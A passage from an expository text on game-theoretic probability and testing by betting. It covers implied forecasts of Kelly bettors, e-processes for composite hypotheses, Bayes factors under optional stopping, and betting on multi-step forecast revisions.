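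Even this assumes that none of his other wealth depends on the outcome. Suppose a farmer has 1 in the game and crops that will be worth 2 if the next day is dry and 1 if it rains. He thinks rain has probability 0.5, and tickets cost 0.5. He buys one as insurance, which leaves him with 2.5 in total whether or not it rains. His implied forecast is 0.75. Money kept outside the game distorts the result even if the amount doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a bettor who follows Kelly's rule believes the probability is 0.6 and has as much in the bank as in the game. At a price of 0.5, he will stake 40% of his playing capital, because he applies the rule to everything he owns. His implied forecast is 0.70.

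So the Bayesian reading is correct for a bettor who follows Kelly's rule, has all his wealth in the game and has no other interest in the outcome. For anyone else, Q describes his bets exactly and his opinions roughly at best. Shafer's reading holds in all of these cases, since capital is Q/P whatever the bettor thinks. But it therefore also covers alternatives chosen on a whim, and P's failure gives us no reason to believe those.

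### Testing a set of distributions

Testing a forecaster means testing many distributions at once, but the forecaster announces a price in every round, so Skeptic always knows what a fair bet is. Scientific hypotheses often don't specify a price. For example, someone might claim that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, the same on every toss, without saying which. Skeptic then doesn't know what to pay for a ticket.

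He could restrict himself to bets that give him no advantage under either probability. If his capital K becomes a after heads and b after tails, this requires

0.3a + 0.7b ≤ K and 0.7a + 0.3b ≤ K.

Adding the two inequalities and halving gives (a + b)/2 ≤ K, so a Skeptic who thinks the coin is fair never expects to gain on any toss. Yet 50 heads in 100 tosses would be strong evidence against both 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads.

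The solution is to play two games on the same tosses, one at a price of 0.3 and the other at 0.7, and to report the smaller capital. Suppose Skeptic bets by a forecast of 0.5 in both. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, he has about 6,100 in each game, which is strong evidence against the claim. If 70 are heads, he has a very large capital in the first game but only about 0.0003 in the second. He should report 0.0003, because a coin with probability 0.7 of heads explains the tosses well.

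Statisticians call such a process an *e-process*. It is never negative, and its expected value when Skeptic stops is at most 1 under every distribution in the set, whatever rule he uses to decide when to stop. Ruf and colleagues give an equivalent definition, which requires that for each distribution in the set, some martingale under that distribution starts at 1 and never falls below the e-process. The martingale can differ from one distribution to another. Ville's inequality therefore carries over. If the probability of heads is 0.3, the number Skeptic reports never exceeds his capital in the first game, so his chance of ever reporting C or more is at most 1/C.

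But the e-process no longer has a single implied alternative. Over two tosses, the example gives:

| String | Capital at price 0.3 | Capital at price 0.7 | Smaller capital | Times its probability at 0.3 | Times its probability at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 00 | 0.51 | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

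The last two columns are different, and each adds up to only 0.80 because taking the smaller capital discards money. Neither column matches the fair coin that Skeptic used in both games. We could recover the fair coin from the capital in either game separately, but not by multiplying the reported number by a member of the set.

Several papers from 2026 make this distinction. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) observes that when the hypothesis is a single distribution, every e-process lies at or below a martingale, so a tester loses nothing by using ordinary betting strategies. For a set of distributions, an e-process need not be a product of one-round bets. This can matter a lot. In the two-coin example, no single toss offered the fair-coin Skeptic a favorable bet, but the two games together gave him 6,100.

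A Bayesian might prefer to average the two coins into one distribution, with weight 1/2 on each, and to bet against the average. The resulting ratio is a *Bayes factor*. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that its expected value is guaranteed to be 1 only under the average, and that validity under every member of the set is a strictly stronger property. In the example, the Bayes factor for a fair coin is 1 after one toss. After two tosses it is 0.25/0.21 = 1.19 if they differ and 0.25/0.29 = 0.86 if they agree. At any fixed number of tosses its expected value is 1 under both coins, thanks to the symmetry between them. Now let Skeptic stop after the first toss if it is heads, and otherwise toss once more. If the probability of heads is 0.7, the expected value is

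0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (0.7 × 1.19 + 0.3 × 0.86) = 1.03.

He has gained an advantage just by choosing when to stop. Chugg and colleagues point out more generally that measures valid at each fixed time may not be valid at a time that depends on the data.

If the hypothesis allows every constant probability of heads, Skeptic can't gain from one-round bets. His capital would have to satisfy pK(s1) + (1 − p)K(s0) ≤ K(s) for every p between 0 and 1. Letting p approach 1 shows that heads can't increase his capital, and letting it approach 0 shows the same for tails. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves the corresponding result for the hypothesis that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, then constructs an e-process that can provide evidence against that hypothesis. One such construction divides Skeptic's Q(s) by the probability that the best constant p in hindsight gives to s. For the last-outcome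 bettor of the previous section, with a forecast of 1/2 on the first toss, this gives 4,766 after 20 alternating tosses. That equals his capital at a price of 1/2, because 1/2 is the constant price that leaves him with the least when half the tosses are heads.

The paper also explains why one-round bets fail. If a process is a supermartingale under two distributions, it is also a supermartingale under any distribution that follows the first for a while and then switches to the second. A coin whose probability of heads keeps switching between 0.3 and 0.7 can easily produce 50 heads in 100 tosses. A Skeptic who must make every bet acceptable under both probabilities is in effect testing the claim that the coin may switch between them, which those tosses don't count against.

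A forecaster may intend this weaker claim. In the game with separate buying and selling prices, he announces an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.7. Supermartingales are enough here, since the probability can be anywhere in the interval on each toss. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022), in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, prove that for every interval of positive length, some sequence of single prices that changes from toss to toss has exactly the same random sequences as the interval, under each of four definitions of randomness based on betting. No program can compute such a sequence. Persiau and colleagues conclude that intervals have a practical advantage, because a person can write one down.

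Some sets are easier to handle. Suppose the claim is that heads has probability at most 0.5, and Skeptic's alternative is 0.6. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) treats a family of problems that includes this one, and finds that the log-optimal bet is the likelihood ratio against the boundary of the set. Skeptic therefore bets as if tickets cost 0.5, so heads multiplies his capital by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the probability of heads is really 0.4, his capital after one toss averages 0.96 of what he started with, so the bet is still valid. But the strategy has a different implied alternative for each member of the set. Multiplying the two factors by the probabilities of heads and tails gives 0.6 and 0.4 if heads has probability 0.5, and 0.48 and 0.48 if it has probability 0.4, which add up to 0.04 less than 1.

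The correspondence is more reliable in the other direction, from a distribution to a bet. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* proves that, for any set of distributions and any alternative Q, a log-optimal bet exists and is unique except on outcomes to which Q gives probability zero. The bet is the ratio of Q to a particular P*, whose total probability may be less than 1. In the one-sided example, P* is the coin with probability 0.5. Someone who knows the bet but not P* can't recover Q.

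### Forecasts several steps ahead

A weather forecaster usually publishes probabilities for the whole week and revises them every day. Suppose that on Monday morning Forecaster announces a joint distribution for Monday and Tuesday: 0.3 for rain on both days, 0.2 for rain on Monday only, 0.1 for rain on Tuesday only and 0.4 for no rain. Skeptic pays 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains on both days. It rains on Monday. The conditional probability of rain on Tuesday is now 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and if Forecaster announces 0.6, Skeptic can sell his ticket for 0.60.

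Vovk argues that we have no right to expect this. A serious forecaster receives data from weather stations around the world overnight, and no one could list in advance everything he might learn. If he announces 0.8 on Tuesday morning, Skeptic sells for 0.80 and gains 0.50, of which 0.30 comes from Monday's rain and 0.20 from the difference between the new forecast and the conditional probability. In Vovk's version of the game, the formula for Skeptic's capital has a separate term for bets on such revisions. If Forecaster always updates by conditioning, this term is zero, and Skeptic can do all his testing one step ahead.

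Revising forecasts in this way doesn't make Forecaster incoherent. Vovk proves that if every forecast gives positive probability to every possible sequence of outcomes, any series of forecasts could have come from someone who conditioned properly in a larger probability space containing the information that the game leaves out. Skeptic therefore has no system of bets that could bring him a gain but never a loss.

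Skeptic can still catch a forecaster whose revisions follow a pattern. Suppose Forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.5 two days ahead and 0.6 one day ahead. Each day Skeptic spends all his capital on tickets at 0.5 and sells them the next morning at 0.6. After 20 trades he has 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times his starting capital. A revision toward zero would have ruined him but not put him in debt, so his strategy is prudent.

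Looking further ahead also weakens the law of large numbers. Vovk considers someone who makes a decision each day, with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next K days. She could instead have followed the forecasts, always choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. Over N days, the total loss from following the forecasts exceeds the loss from her actual decisions by at most 2√(KN log(1/ε)), unless Skeptic can turn 1 into 1/ε. For daily decisions over ten years, with K = 7 and ε = 0.05, this allows an excess of 0.15 per day. If K is as large as N, no useful bound is possible, because every decision could depend on the weather on the last day and a single surprise could make them all turn out badly.

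The Skeptic who made 38 from the revisions never held a ticket when the weather determined its value. His capital therefore contains no forecast of rain, and we cannot write it as Q(s)/P(s) for strings s of wet and dry days. To recover a distribution from it, we would need to know the probability Forecaster gave each of his own revisions, but Forecaster's prices determine only the average revision. A ticket that costs 0.5 today is fair if tomorrow's price will be 0.4 or 0.6, and also if it will be 0.1 or 0.9, provided that in either case the two prices are equally likely. Skeptic's purchase implies a probability of 0.6 for the upward revision in the first case and 0.9 in the second.
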